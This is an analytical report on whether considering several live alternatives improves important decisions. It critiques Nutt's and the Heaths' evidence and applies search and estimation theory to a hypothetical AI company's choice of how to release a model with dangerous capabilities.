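# Does requiring several live alternatives improve high-stakes technology decisions?

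## The claim and its terms

Organisations often make important decisions by asking whether to adopt a single proposal, such as buying a company or launching a product. Some management advice holds that this is a poor way to decide, and that managers should first find at least one more course of action. Paul Nutt of Ohio State University supplied much of the evidence from the 1980s onward by studying the decisions of senior managers in companies, hospitals and government agencies. The advice reached a wide public in 2013 through *Decisive*, a book by the brothers Chip Heath, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, and Dan Heath, then a senior fellow at Duke University.

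### What the Heaths claimed

Chip Heath made the claim in *Making great decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly conversation. He said that leadership teams consider only one alternative in 70 percent of important strategic decisions, and that decisions improve "dramatically" when they consider a second. As evidence of the improvement, he cited a medium-sized technology firm whose leaders reviewed decisions they had made ten years earlier. The share of "hits" was six times higher when the team had considered two alternatives than when it had considered one. The 70 percent figure comes from Nutt, and the sixfold difference from a German study by Hans Georg Gemünden and Jürgen Hauschildt. These are the figures as Heath gave them; the report examines the studies later.

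The sixfold figure is easy to misread if the rating it refers to is left out. In strategy+business' *Smarter executive decision making is within reach*, Dan Heath said that a second option made a decision six times more likely to be rated "very successful" later. Few decisions with one alternative can have earned that rating, because a share can grow sixfold only if it starts below 17 percent. Krakovsky (2013), in an article on the book for Stanford's business school, didn't mention the rating and wrote that people who had considered even one more alternative "did six times better". Nutt's own contrast is much smaller. According to IMD's *Rethinking out of the box*, over half of the decisions with one alternative failed, compared with less than a third of the rest. If every decision that did not fail succeeded, the success rate rose from under half to a little over two-thirds.

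### One decision and its options

Suppose a company has just trained an AI model, and its testers find that the model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Both security teams and criminals would value that ability. It may also lie above a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. If management now asks "Do we release it or not?", it faces a whether-or-not decision, in which it weighs one alternative only against the status quo. In this report, an alternative is a course of action other than leaving things as they are. The status quo option, which is counted separately, is to not act or to continue as before. Here, that means keeping the model inside the company.

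The same managers could have worked from a longer option set, which is everything under consideration at the moment of choice, the status quo included:

- general release, with the ability intact;
- release to everyone with the dangerous ability blocked;
- restricted access, for vetted users such as security firms;
- delay until a named safeguard passes a test that the company has fixed in advance;
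- no release.

These are four alternatives and the status quo. The delay counts as an alternative because it commits the company to build a named safeguard and to release the model if the test is passed, even though for some weeks an outsider could not tell it from no release. Without the safeguard and the test, the delay would be the status quo.

A listed option is a live alternative if the company could carry it out, it differs in substance from the others, and management would choose it if the evidence favoured it. Blocking the ability is not live if a determined user could, in an afternoon, remove any block the engineers know of. Restricting access is not live if nobody in the company can check who the applicants are. A sham alternative has no real chance of being chosen and is listed only to satisfy a rule or make a preferred option look better. Shams can appear, for example, where the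 law requires options to be compared.

The Heaths had live alternatives in mind. Dan Heath spoke of two "solid" options, and the summary of their method that Morris reposted as *Chip and Dan Heath on “Four principles for making better decisions”* calls for two "robust" ones. The book's back matter, in the Heath Brothers' *Next Steps* (2013), tells readers to keep searching until they have two really good options and to drop any option that has no advocates.

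A case in the same pages shows how a whether-or-not question can hide other options. The founders of Mixed Chicks, a small maker of hair products, believed that a retailer with $3 billion in revenue had copied their brand, and they agonised over whether or not to sue. Experts put the legal costs at $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The Heaths suggest that the founders could spend that money on advertising or ten new salespeople instead. Psychologists use the term "opportunity cost neglect" for not thinking of what else the same money, time or chance could be used for. In the AI company, the scarce resource might be its security engineers, who can prepare a general release this quarter or build the block, but not both.

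### Why alternatives are hard to count

The claim is about the number of alternatives, but writers on the subject count them differently, mainly because of the status quo. "Release or not" contains one alternative, or two options if the status quo counts as an option. IMD describes executives who think of one plausible solution and compare it with the current situation, which is one alternative. Yet its account of Nutt contrasts decisions with "just one alternative" and decisions with "two or more options". If the status quo counts as an option, every whether-or-not decision belongs in both groups. *Stop Jumping to Solutions!*, by the same three authors in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that executives home in on "a couple of options", which may or may not be the same habit as comparing one solution with the current situation.

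The Heaths make the same slip. In a practice case about a sales executive deciding whether to cut prices for government customers, they list doing nothing as the first option. They also cite a study of teenagers' decisions by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found no explicit alternatives "or one" in 65 percent of cases and two or more in 30 percent. Because the 65 percent combines none with one, it doesn't show how many of the teenagers had a definite proposal in front of them.

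Two accounts describe the sixfold figure differently. Chip Heath describes a comparison of two alternatives with one. In *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, the blogger nishio summarizes the German study as covering decisions with two to four choices, with a main comparison of three with two. The accounts agree if the researchers counted the status quo and Heath did not, which seems the most likely reading, though neither account states it. Anyone who turns the finding into a rule has to decide first whether the status quo counts. If it does, the AI company already meets a rule of "at least two options" with "release or not." Management would have to look for another way of releasing the model if the rule were "at least two alternatives" to the status quo.

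Versions of one plan don't count as separate alternatives. A product team might offer general release on the first of the month, general release two weeks later, and general release at a lower price for the first year, but all three are general release. A rough test is whether some discovery would rule out one option but not another. If criminals turn out to be able to use the model's ability at scale, all three plans fail, while restricted access may still work. The test is rough because some discoveries, such as that an outsider has stolen the model, would damage every option. Staged release, in which a developer makes a model available in steps, to more users or with more functions each time, is a separate alternative if the company would really stop between steps on bad news, and a form of general release if it wouldn't.

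The count of alternatives also depends on when someone takes it. The Heaths describe Sophia, a woman in her late twenties who wonders whether or not to move from Fort Wayne to Chicago in the hope of meeting a husband. They normally treat "whether or not" as a warning, but they accept it in her case because she had already thought about a new job elsewhere and about trying harder to meet people where she was. A researcher would count one alternative from her final question alone, but at least three after following her for a year. Similarly, an AI company might reject restricted access on Monday, for good reasons, and ask on Friday whether or not to release with the ability blocked. The minutes of Friday's meeting alone would make its decision look narrower than it was.

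### Four measures of a good decision

The claim that more alternatives make decisions better also needs a measure of "better", and the literature uses at least four. Process quality is how well people decided given what they could have known then. Outcome quality is how well things turned out, which depends partly on luck. The use rate, Nutt's main measure of success, is the share of decisions still in force after a set time. *Poor decisionmaking is commonplace*, a summary of his work on more than 400 decisions, reports that organisations were not making full use of about half of them after two years and never used a third of them. The fourth measure is the deciders' own later judgement, which is the basis for the sixfold figure.

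A poor decision process can still lead to a good outcome. Suppose the chief executive of the AI company orders a general release after a ten-minute meeting, without opening the testers' report. By coincidence, the makers of the affected software had repaired the worst of the flaws a week earlier. No serious attack follows, and two years later the model is still on sale. The outcome was good, but the process was poor because the executive did not know about the repairs and had not looked at the danger. The decision counts as a success in the use rate, and the executive will probably call it a fine decision in hindsight. The Heaths make the same point with roulette, where a win is no evidence of skill in deciding. A good process can also precede a bad outcome, as when a company carefully compares five options and picks restricted access, but a thief then steals a customer's password.

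Such luck tends to even out over hundreds of similar decisions, so researchers can learn about the decision process from average outcomes. This helps with studying routine business decisions, but less with studying choices about dangerous AI models, which are few and differ a good deal from one another.

The use rate also has problems. It suits decisions about equipment and buildings, which Nutt's collection includes, because an organisation that stops using a new building after a year has usually made a mistake. But an AI developer may retire a successful model after eight months because it has a better one, and a two-year use rate would count that as a failure. It would also count a harmful policy as a success if nobody dared to reverse it.

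Managers' ratings of their own decisions raise a different problem. The managers in the German study graded their decisions years afterwards (ten by Heath's account, eight by nishio's), when they knew the results and presumably remembered something of how they had decided. Managers who believe that comparing options is good practice may grade a decision more kindly because they remember doing so. Ratings would then rise with the number of alternatives even if comparing them had not improved the decisions. Popular accounts further blur the difference between the measures. Johnson's New York Times essay *How to Make a Big Decision* (2018) says that the participants themselves judged Nutt's failures to have failed, although continued use was one of Nutt's key indicators. Readers of the essay would think that the American and German studies measured success in the same way, and so that they confirm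 each other more closely than they do.

### Three claims in one

Even after we settle how to count alternatives and how to measure the quality of a decision, "more alternatives make better decisions" can mean three things. The first is a claim of association, that the better decisions in the past tended to have more alternatives. The second is a causal claim, that if this AI company adds restricted access to its list and takes it seriously, its choice is likely to be better than it would have been. The third is a claim about rules, that if a law or company policy requires managers to compare at least two live alternatives before every release, releases will go better on average.

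Popular accounts move between them quickly. Johnson reports a "strong correlation" between the number of alternatives and success, and in the next paragraph tells readers that they are "almost always better off" turning a whether-or-not question into a choice among several paths. In a few sentences in strategy+business, Dan Heath goes from Nutt's finding that only 29 percent of organisations considered more than one alternative, to the dividends of "adding a second option", to asking what would happen if an organisation made no important decision without two solid options. In hiring, that would mean holding out for two worthy candidates.

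Considering several alternatives could be associated with better decisions without causing them. An AI company with a large safety staff is likely to have a working filter and a vetting scheme available, which gives it more options, and the same staff would catch trouble early whichever option it chose. Its releases would go better than those of a rival with few safety staff even if comparing the options contributed nothing. In an endnote, the Heaths concede that the German evidence is "correlational rather than causal". They add that the advantage of several alternatives appeared in both simple and complex decisions, which is evidence against the explanation that only easy decisions came with alternatives, but not against the explanation based on staff and resources. Most readers, however, saw causal wording, in which adding one alternative "makes" very good decisions more likely.

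Even if the causal claim is true, the rule could still fail. In an interview published by Rotman, the University of Toronto's management school, Chip Heath advises people to force themselves to come up with a second alternative. Someone who takes that advice wants the alternative, but a manager under orders may want only to fill in the form, which a sham alternative would accomplish. The rule also requires a second option when finding one is not worth the delay, as when the model's only safe use is obvious to everyone.

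A rule requiring alternatives might also work for reasons that have little to do with better thinking about one choice. Olivier Sibony, the McKinsey consultant in conversation with Chip Heath in McKinsey Quarterly, says that his teams always asked people who recommended an investment to present their second-best choice as well. The second-best was rarely better than the first, but head office could see that both proposals from one business unit might be good while both from another were not. This is an anecdote, and Sibony says only that the practice "worked quite well". In his account, though, the requirement helped even though managers' first choices were mostly right, and a study of how individual managers choose would not have detected that benefit.

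## What theory predicts about adding an option

The causal claim is the easiest of the three to examine theoretically. Under simple assumptions, we can calculate with a little arithmetic how much a second alternative is worth to managers who judge their options correctly, and see what reduces that value.

### The gain from choice

Suppose a company can either keep the status quo, which we value at 0, or adopt an alternative whose value it doesn't yet know. That value follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The average alternative is therefore worth the same as the status quo, though some are much better and some much worse. If one standard deviation is $10 million, a value of 0.4 means $4 million. We assume for now that the managers learn the true value of every alternative, at no cost, before they choose.

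With one alternative, the status quo is better half the time, so the company keeps it and gets 0. The other half of the time, the company adopts the alternative. Its average value is then the mean of the upper half of the bell curve, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The expected value of the choice is half of that, or 0.40.

With n alternatives, the company takes the best of n draws, or 0 if all of them are negative. If the draws are independent and each has probability Φ(x) of falling below x, the probability that all n fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. The expected value of the best choice is then the integral of 1 − Φ(x)ⁿ from zero to infinity.

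| Alternatives | Expected value of the best choice | Gain from the last one added | Chance that the last one added wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.12 | 19% |

The gains shrink because a new alternative helps only if it beats the status quo and everything already on the list, which happens less often as the list grows. When it does, it improves the choice by almost as much as earlier ones did: 0.80 on average for the first alternative, 0.75 for the second and 0.71 for the third.

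A second alternative thus raises the expected value by about 70 percent. But it can at most double the share of very successful decisions, as long as it is no more likely than the first to be very successful. If 5 percent of alternatives would turn out very successful, the chance that at least one of two would is at most 10 percent. The sixfold difference that the Heaths took from the German study must therefore have some other source as well, such as better managers, better second alternatives, or chance.

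The gain also depends on how good the status quo is. If a typical alternative is one standard deviation worse than the status quo, a second alternative adds only 0.08 standard deviations. If the company can't stay as it is, for example because its only machine is beyond repair, a second alternative adds 0.56.

### Options that resemble each other

These figures are for alternatives with independent values, but real alternatives often succeed or fail together. Suppose two alternatives have values X and Y with correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The larger of X and Y equals their average plus half the distance between them. Their expected average is 0. Their difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), so the expected distance between them is 2√((1 − ρ)/π). Without a status quo, the better one is therefore worth √((1 − ρ)/π) in expectation.

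The better of two alternatives is worth 0.56 when they are independent, 0.40 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.18 at a correlation of 0.9. When the status quo is available at 0, the second alternative adds half as much, which is 0.28, 0.20 and 0.09 respectively. The AI company's options of general release this month and general release two weeks later probably have a correlation well above 0.9, so adding the second is worth almost nothing. Options that do well in opposite circumstances are worth more than independent ones. At a correlation of −0.5, the better of two is worth 0.69.

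The number of alternatives is therefore a poor guide to the gain from having them. Two alternatives that rest on different assumptions can be more valuable than five that all depend on the same safeguard working.

### When to stop looking

Finding an alternative and learning its value takes money and time. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, modelled the problem as a set of closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. The searcher pays a fee to open a box and may have to wait to learn what it holds. The searcher can stop at any point and take either the best reward found so far or a fallback, which here is the status quo.

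If a company's best option so far is worth y, one more draw from the standard normal distribution improves on it by an average of g(y) = φ(y) − y(1 − Φ(y)), where φ(y) is the height of the bell curve at y and Φ(y) is the area under it to the left of y. If there is no penalty for delay, the company should search again whenever g(y) exceeds the search fee. The expected improvement is 0.40 when the company has only the status quo, worth 0, and 0.10 once it holds an option worth 0.9. So if the fee is 0.1, the company should search until it finds an option worth more than 0.9. If the fee is 0.2, it should stop at about 0.5.

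Delay further lowers the value at which the company should stop searching. Suppose that waiting for the next box reduces everything the company eventually collects to a fraction β of its value. Another search is then worthwhile if β × g(y) is greater than the fee plus (1 − β) × y. The last term is the value lost by delaying the option already in hand, and it grows with the value of that option. With a fee of 0.1 and a 10 percent loss from waiting, the company should stop once it has an option worth at least 0.58, instead of 0.9.

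The right number of alternatives thus depends on how good the first one is, but a rule requiring two applies regardless. Suppose again that a search costs 0.1 and waiting costs nothing. A second search brings an expected gain of 0.03 if the first alternative is worth 1.5, which is less than the search costs, and 0.27 if the first is worth 0.3, which is more. On average, the rule falls only about 0.01 short of managers who judge perfectly whether to make the second search, because most first alternatives are poor enough to justify it. At a search cost of 0.3, however, the rule does slightly worse than never looking for a second alternative.

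Weitzman's example shows how little a second alternative can add when the first is strong. A research department can develop either of two production processes. The first costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with a probability of 20 percent and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, the first process alone is worth 55.5 and the second alone 19.7. If the department can try both in the best order, it can expect 56.3, only 0.8 more than from the first alone. The best order begins with the second process, even though it is worth less alone, because a success there would end the search.

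The long shot comes first because the department sees each result before committing. Nobody has to take a box with terrible contents, so opening one loses only the fee and the time spent waiting, and the worst outcomes don't affect the order of search. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, let the searcher take a box unopened and found that this could change both the best order and the stopping rule. Managers are usually somewhere between these two cases because they have looked into the box, but not very well.

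### When the estimates are wrong

A manager who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer’s Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Its opening example, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), has three options that are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate is right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1, but choosing the highest introduces a bias. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the manager, who gets 0, is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten.

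The options in that example were equally good, so there was nothing to gain from choosing between them. Suppose instead that two alternatives have true values drawn from the standard normal distribution, and that the estimation errors have the same spread. The estimates then have a variance of 2, and the higher one averages √2 × 0.56, or 0.80. On average, half of an estimate's distance from 0 is true value and half is error, so the winner looks worth 0.80 but is worth 0.40. Comparing the two still helps, because an alternative picked at random would be worth 0, but it helps half as much as the managers will think. With ten alternatives, the winner looks worth 2.18 and is worth 1.09, so both the real gain and the disappointment are larger.

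The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, but the reduction is less than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation. When three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the manager picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. Ben-Haim's notes still show the old figures.

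Errors that the options share have a different effect. Smith and Winkler give the example of competing plans for developing an oil field that all use the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, it raises every plan's estimated value equally. This doesn't distort the choice among the plans, and the chosen plan disappoints less on average, but the company may still drill when it should have left the field alone. Similarly, comparing plans for using an AI model won't reveal a mistake about the model that all the plans share.

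Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and move it towards the value expected beforehand. In the example with two alternatives, this means halving both estimates. The forecast is then right on average, but the same alternative is still chosen. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. Suppose one alternative has an estimate of 2 with an error variance four times the variance of true values, and another has an estimate of 1 with an error variance a quarter of it. The correction reduces the first estimate to 0.4 and the second to 0.8, so the second alternative is chosen.

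The correction needs a prior, which is a belief, formed before anyone studies this option, about how good such options generally are. Ben-Haim asks where managers would get one. Managers opening a new shop in a chain of 400 can base it on the other 399, but a company with a new kind of AI model has much less evidence to base it on.

### An option that wins by mistake

When every estimate is equally noisy, considering more options still helps on average. It can do harm when one option has a small chance of an enormous loss and managers have estimated that risk badly.

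Suppose the AI company would gain 1 for certain by restricting access. General release would bring a gain of 2 with 97 percent probability, and a loss of 100 with 3 percent probability, if criminals use the model for an attack. The true expected value of general release is 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 100, or −1.06, which is worse than keeping the model inside the company. The testers don't know the probability of an attack, so they estimate it from the share of disasters in 12 independent exercises, each with the same 3 percent chance of ending in disaster.

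That estimate is right on average, but 69 percent of the time the testers see no disaster in 12 exercises and put the risk at zero. They then value general release at 2, so they prefer it to restricted access. One disaster would put the estimated risk above 8 percent and rule out general release. The company would gain 1 if restricted access were the only alternative, but it can expect to lose 0.43 when general release is also on the list. It may never learn of its mistake, because 97 percent of such releases go well.

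A prior would help. If the company starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one disaster in 33 exercises, 12 clean exercises lower the estimated risk only to one in 45. General release then looks worth −0.27, and restricted access looks better. It would take 70 clean exercises for general release to look better. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests another remedy, judging the winning option on a second, independent estimate. That works well for ordinary errors but less well for rare disasters, because two rounds of 12 exercises would both come out clean 48 percent of the time.

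### Developing several options at once

Better information before the final choice also reduces such errors, and starting to build more than one option is one way to get it. Richard Nelson, an economist who worked on US Air Force research policy at the RAND Corporation, made this case in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks his example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, and needs another $50 million and 20 months, or poor, and needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good.

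With one prototype, the project is expected to cost $90 million and take 58 months. A second prototype costs another $10 million, but it cuts the chance of being left with only poor designs from 60 to 36 percent, which lowers the expected total cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. A third would raise the expected cost to $90.8 million and cut the time to 46.5 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

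Scherer objects that Nelson compared building several prototypes at once only with building a single one. The Air Force could instead build one, test it, and start another only if the first design was poor. Building up to three prototypes this way has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than building any number at once, but takes 65.7 months. This slower plan is better than building two at once only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

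The example favours parallel work partly because a prototype costs little compared with the finished aircraft. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959) lists three conditions for parallel work: cheap prototypes, a large technical advance and real uncertainty about which approach is best. Such uncertainty can last for years. Scherer recounts that in December 1941 the American atomic bomb programme regarded gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge as the most promising ways to produce bomb material. It cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later, after the method proved intractable. Diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb.

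In Nelson's analysis, the Air Force pays to learn about a second prototype and can still choose it when the results come in. An AI company does the same when it builds a filter and a vetting scheme at the same time. If it only describes both in a memo, it has a longer list of options but no better information about either.

### Who supplies the options

So far the managers have found their own alternatives, but in large organisations decision-makers often depend on proposals from others, who have their own aims. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a proposer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as a school superintendent who puts a budget to local voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law.

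Suppose the deciding voter wants spending of 50 and minds overspending as much as underspending. The status quo is 20, so she will accept anything up to 80, which is as far above 50 as 20 is below it. A superintendent who wants as much as possible proposes 80 and gets it. Nobody offers 50, although both she and the superintendent prefer it to the status quo.

A worse fallback makes the proposer stronger. With a fallback of 10, the superintendent can get 90, but with a fallback of 40, only 60. If the fallback is 50 or more, no higher proposal can pass. This is why Romer and Rosenthal doubted a plan, then before Congress, to review federal programmes' budgets from zero. The plan was meant to save money, but an agency that people can't do without could use the threat of a zero budget to win a larger one. In a company, the proposer may also be the person who describes the fallback to the board.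 A product chief who persuades directors that a rival will take the whole market by spring makes their fallback look worse, even though the company's position hasn't changed.

Suppose a rule obliges the superintendent to offer two proposals. She offers 80 and 95, and the voter still picks 80. The 95 is a sham alternative, even if it is fully costed. But if a parents' group can put its own proposal of 50 on the ballot, the 50 wins. An independent offer of 60 would also beat 80. In this model, the voter gains from a second proposal only if its author's goals differ from the superintendent's.

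The model rests on strong assumptions. The proposer knows exactly what the voters want and, in the basic version, always wants to spend more. If she wanted only 65, she would propose 65, and if she wanted the same as the voter, her control of the agenda would do no harm. Romer and Rosenthal also found an advantage in having a single proposer. With several voters and open competition, each proposal may lose to another, leaving no stable winner, whereas a single proposer always produces a decision. Their paper is also theoretical. They suggested a test using Oregon school districts, where the fallback depended on a tax base from 1916, but had no results.

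### A formula that fits Nutt's figures

*How Often Do Companies Make Right Decisions*, a one-page paper by Biney, DesArmier, the computer scientist Vladik Kreinovich and colleagues at the University of Texas at El Paso, applies this kind of reasoning to Nutt's finding that about half of decisions with one alternative succeeded, compared with two-thirds of those with more. In their model, a company has one major competitor and succeeds if its project is better than the competitor's. If each considers one alternative, the company succeeds half the time. If the company considers two and the competitor one, each of the three projects is equally likely to be the best, so the company, which has two of them, succeeds two-thirds of the time.

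The close match is weak evidence for the model. Many of the hospitals and government agencies among Nutt's cases have no single rival, and his use rate doesn't measure success against a competitor. The predicted success rates also depend on the number of competitors. Against two rivals that each consider one alternative, they are one third with one alternative and one half with two.

Slightly fewer than half of the decisions with one alternative succeeded, which Biney and colleagues explain by noting that some competitors consider two. They don't make the same correction for decisions with two alternatives. If 29 percent of competitors consider two, in line with Nutt's own count, the predicted success rate is 45 percent for decisions with one alternative. For decisions with two, the prediction falls from 67 to 62 percent, which is further from Nutt's result.

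A model without any competitor gives the same chances of success, exactly one-half with one alternative and two-thirds with two. In this model, a decision succeeds if the company finds something better than the status quo. The values of the alternatives are normally distributed, centred on the status quo, and have a correlation of 0.5. Both models give a three-quarters chance of success with three alternatives, so the success rate of such decisions couldn't distinguish the models either.

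If every company took the Heaths' advice and considered two alternatives, the result would depend on whether the companies were competing. In a contest between two companies, where one's success is the other's failure, each would be back to winning half the time. Without the contest, each could succeed two-thirds of the time. The formula fits Nutt's two percentages but doesn't explain them, since they are compatible with either result and also with a mere association between considering a second alternative and succeeding.

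## Studies that followed business decisions to their results

Nutt's percentages have several possible explanations. They come from *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999), which pooled two decades of research on 356 ordinary decisions by managers in medium-sized and large companies, hospitals and public agencies in the United States and Canada. About a quarter of the decisions concerned products or services, a fifth equipment, and a tenth reorganisations such as mergers.

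### How Nutt collected his cases

An executive in each organisation suggested a current decision, usually their own, and supplied documents about it. Nutt interviewed the decision maker and one other participant separately, and asked each to describe the steps they had taken. He wrote up the sequence, let both correct it, and asked the decision maker to explain any remaining differences. He kept a case only if the accounts agreed and gave enough detail.

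To identify the managers' tactics, Nutt sorted one-page summaries of the cases into piles until the piles no longer overlapped. A colleague who repeated the sorting agreed with him 90 percent of the time. In *The Conduct of Decision Making*, Nutt (1986) estimated that each case took about 20 hours of work. After seven years he had at most 84 cases that met his tests, with about 50 more pending.

Two participants other than the decision maker reported whether the organisation had put the decision to use, how long that had taken and how valuable it was. They reported again two years after the decision first took effect. This avoids a weakness of the German study, in which managers graded their own decisions. However, executives chose which decisions to offer for study. Dropping cases with conflicting accounts may also have removed some of the most bitterly disputed decisions, which are unlikely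 to be typical.

Nutt measured success in two ways. A decision had "sustained use" if it lasted the two years, and "full use" if the organisation still applied all of it at the end. His headline claim that half of all decisions fail matches the stricter measure, full use.

### How the managers looked for solutions

In 223 of the 356 cases, the managers imposed a solution. They started from a ready-made idea, or inferred one from a quick analysis of the problem, and considered nothing else. One manufacturer of air conditioners accepted an outside company's idea for a solar heat pump that depended on a component nobody had managed to build. The firm spent eight years looking for a suitable material. Its chief executive never looked for a heat pump without that component, or for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and gave up only when energy became cheaper.

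In the other 133 cases, the managers first said what they wanted to achieve. Most set an objective, such as lower costs. In 26 cases they used what Nutt calls intervention, in which they showed colleagues that respected organisations perform better and that action was therefore necessary. They then looked for a solution in one of the ways listed below.

| How managers found the solution | Decisions | Sustained use | Full use |
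|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed an existing solution | 223 | 55% | 41% |
| Copied one organisation | 25 | 59% | 59% |
| Combined the practices of several organisations | 21 | 71% | 78% |
| Searched once among vendors or consultants | 34 | 63% | 51% |
| Searched repeatedly among vendors or consultants | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Designed a new solution | 44 | 63% | 53% |

Wider searches did better, but "once" and "repeatedly" refer to rounds of searching, not the number of alternatives. Nutt's example of a single search is a firm that invited proposals and chose among several computer vendors, so those managers may well have had three or four alternatives. In a repeated search, managers studied what was on offer, learned what they needed, and then invited new proposals. The perfect record of managers who searched this way supports learning before choosing at least as much as having a longer list.

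The perfect record for repeated searches is also based on only nine decisions. If the true rate of full use after such searches were 72 percent, nine successes out of nine would still occur about one time in twenty. Nutt's colleague disagreed with him on about a tenth of the classifications, so a few cases could easily have been placed in a different category.

Some of the percentages are inconsistent. A decision in full use after two years should presumably also count as sustained, yet managers who combined several organisations' practices have a higher rate of full use than of sustained use. Sustained use averages 66 percent here for the 133 decisions that began with an objective or an intervention, but 75 percent where the article groups the same decisions by how managers set their direction. The article doesn't explain either discrepancy. Differences of ten points between tactics therefore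 deserve little weight, though the gap between imposed solutions and the widest searches is much larger.

### One option or several

Nutt's direct comparison is two sentences long. Managers considered multiple options in less than 20 percent of their decisions, and those decisions succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the rest. He doesn't say which measure of success he used. The two rates imply an overall success rate between 56 and 59 percent for the 356 decisions, which is close to the 59 percent for sustained use in the table above and well above the 48 percent for full use.

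Fewer than 20 percent of the 356 decisions, or at most 71, had multiple options. With so few, the 14-point difference could be anywhere from about 2 to about 26 points because of sampling error alone.

In the figures people usually quote, 29 percent of decisions had more than one alternative, and the failure rate fell from 52 percent with one alternative to 32 percent with more. IMD's version attributes them to Nutt's "studies" without naming one. The figures don't come from the 1999 article, where the drop was smaller, from 44 to 30 percent.

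The 29 percent figure may come from Nutt's later work, but new cases alone are very unlikely to have raised the share that far from under 20 percent. His 2002 book, *Why Decisions Fail*, drew on more than 400 decisions, and he published another article in 2004. If the collection had grown to 402 decisions, 29 percent would mean 117 with multiple options, at least 46 more than in 1999. Only 46 decisions would have been added, so all of them would need to have had multiple options. With 420 decisions, about four in five of the added ones would still need to have had them.

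A different sample or way of counting is a more likely explanation. The 1999 article lists a 1993 paper by Nutt on how managers identify solution ideas, and an earlier, smaller set of cases could have had a larger share with several alternatives. In the 1986 paper, only 15 percent of processes included a stage in which managers developed competing concepts of their own, but some of the managers who bought ready-made solutions compared bids from several vendors. Counting these buyers would raise the share considerably.

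In all of these figures, whether-or-not decisions make up 70 to 80 percent or more of the total. That is good evidence about how managers in large North American organisations settled ordinary matters in the 1980s and 1990s, provided that the decisions executives chose to offer for study were typical. The exact share depends on the stage of a decision at which the researcher counts the alternatives. According to Nutt, the pivotal decision "always has a 'go/no-go' character", because a series of earlier choices leads up to it. In his example, Denver's pivotal decision was to build a new airport. That looks like a single alternative, but the city had earlier planned to expand its old airport, Stapleton, until that plan ran into legal trouble.

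### What continued use leaves out

Nutt counted a merger as a success if the companies completed it, and a new information system as a failure if the organisation kept using the old one. Two informants can report these facts with little room for opinion, but the facts are weak evidence of whether the merger made money or the system helped anyone.

A harmful product that stays on sale therefore counts as a success. One of the decisions in the 1999 sample was to market infant formula to developing nations. If the company was still doing so in full after two years, the decision had succeeded on both measures, whatever the effect on the infants. In his book, Nutt himself lists Nestlé's marketing of infant formula among decisions that became debacles. He also describes Firestone's best-selling tyres, whose treads could peel off at speed and make a car roll over. Accidents with the tyres had killed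 174 people by the time Firestone's dispute with Ford became bitter and public. A decision to fit the tyres would have passed a two-year test of use if Ford had kept fitting them that long.

A wise cancellation, on the other hand, counts against the decision it reverses. Suppose a hospital opens a burn unit as a trial, finds after six months that it can't staff the unit safely, and closes it. The managers have tested an idea cheaply and acted on the result, but the decision to open the unit still counts as a failure in Nutt's measure. The measure leaves out proposals that managers reject, because Nutt's two years start when an organisation first puts a decision into effect. If a second alternative helped managers see that they should do neither, his data would not show the benefit.

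Whether a decision stays in use also depends on whether people accept it, which can bias the comparison in favour of multiple options. Nutt argues for developing several options because managers can combine their best features into something better, and because they can compare the others with their preferred action "to demonstrate its merits". Showing those merits may win over doubters, and so keep the decision in use, without changing what the managers choose, and a sham alternative could have the same effect. In 1986 Nutt had already described executives who picked site visits and literature that made a pet idea look desirable.

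In Nutt's data, though, use rose with the informants' ratings of a decision's value and tended to fall as decisions took longer to complete, so it isn't an arbitrary measure. Continued use of a new stock-control system or a scanner is a fair sign that it works. It is a much poorer sign when the people harmed by a decision are outside the organisation and have no say in whether it continues.

### The German study

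The sixfold difference comes from a much smaller study, *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (Gemünden and Hauschildt, 1985), published in an operational research journal. *Alternativenzahl und Effizienz von Entscheidungen* (Hauschildt, 1982), a University of Kiel working paper, had covered the same subject three years earlier. Secondary accounts, including nishio's summary, describe 83 decisions by the top managers of one German firm, who judged them again about eight years later. Each decision had two to four options. Those with three did far better than those with two, while the few with four did worse.

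These accounts match Chip Heath's only if the researchers counted the status quo as an option. That seems likely, but if they left it out, the study contains no whether-or-not decisions. The sixfold figure would then compare three alternatives with two, and would not support the Heaths' advice to find a second one.

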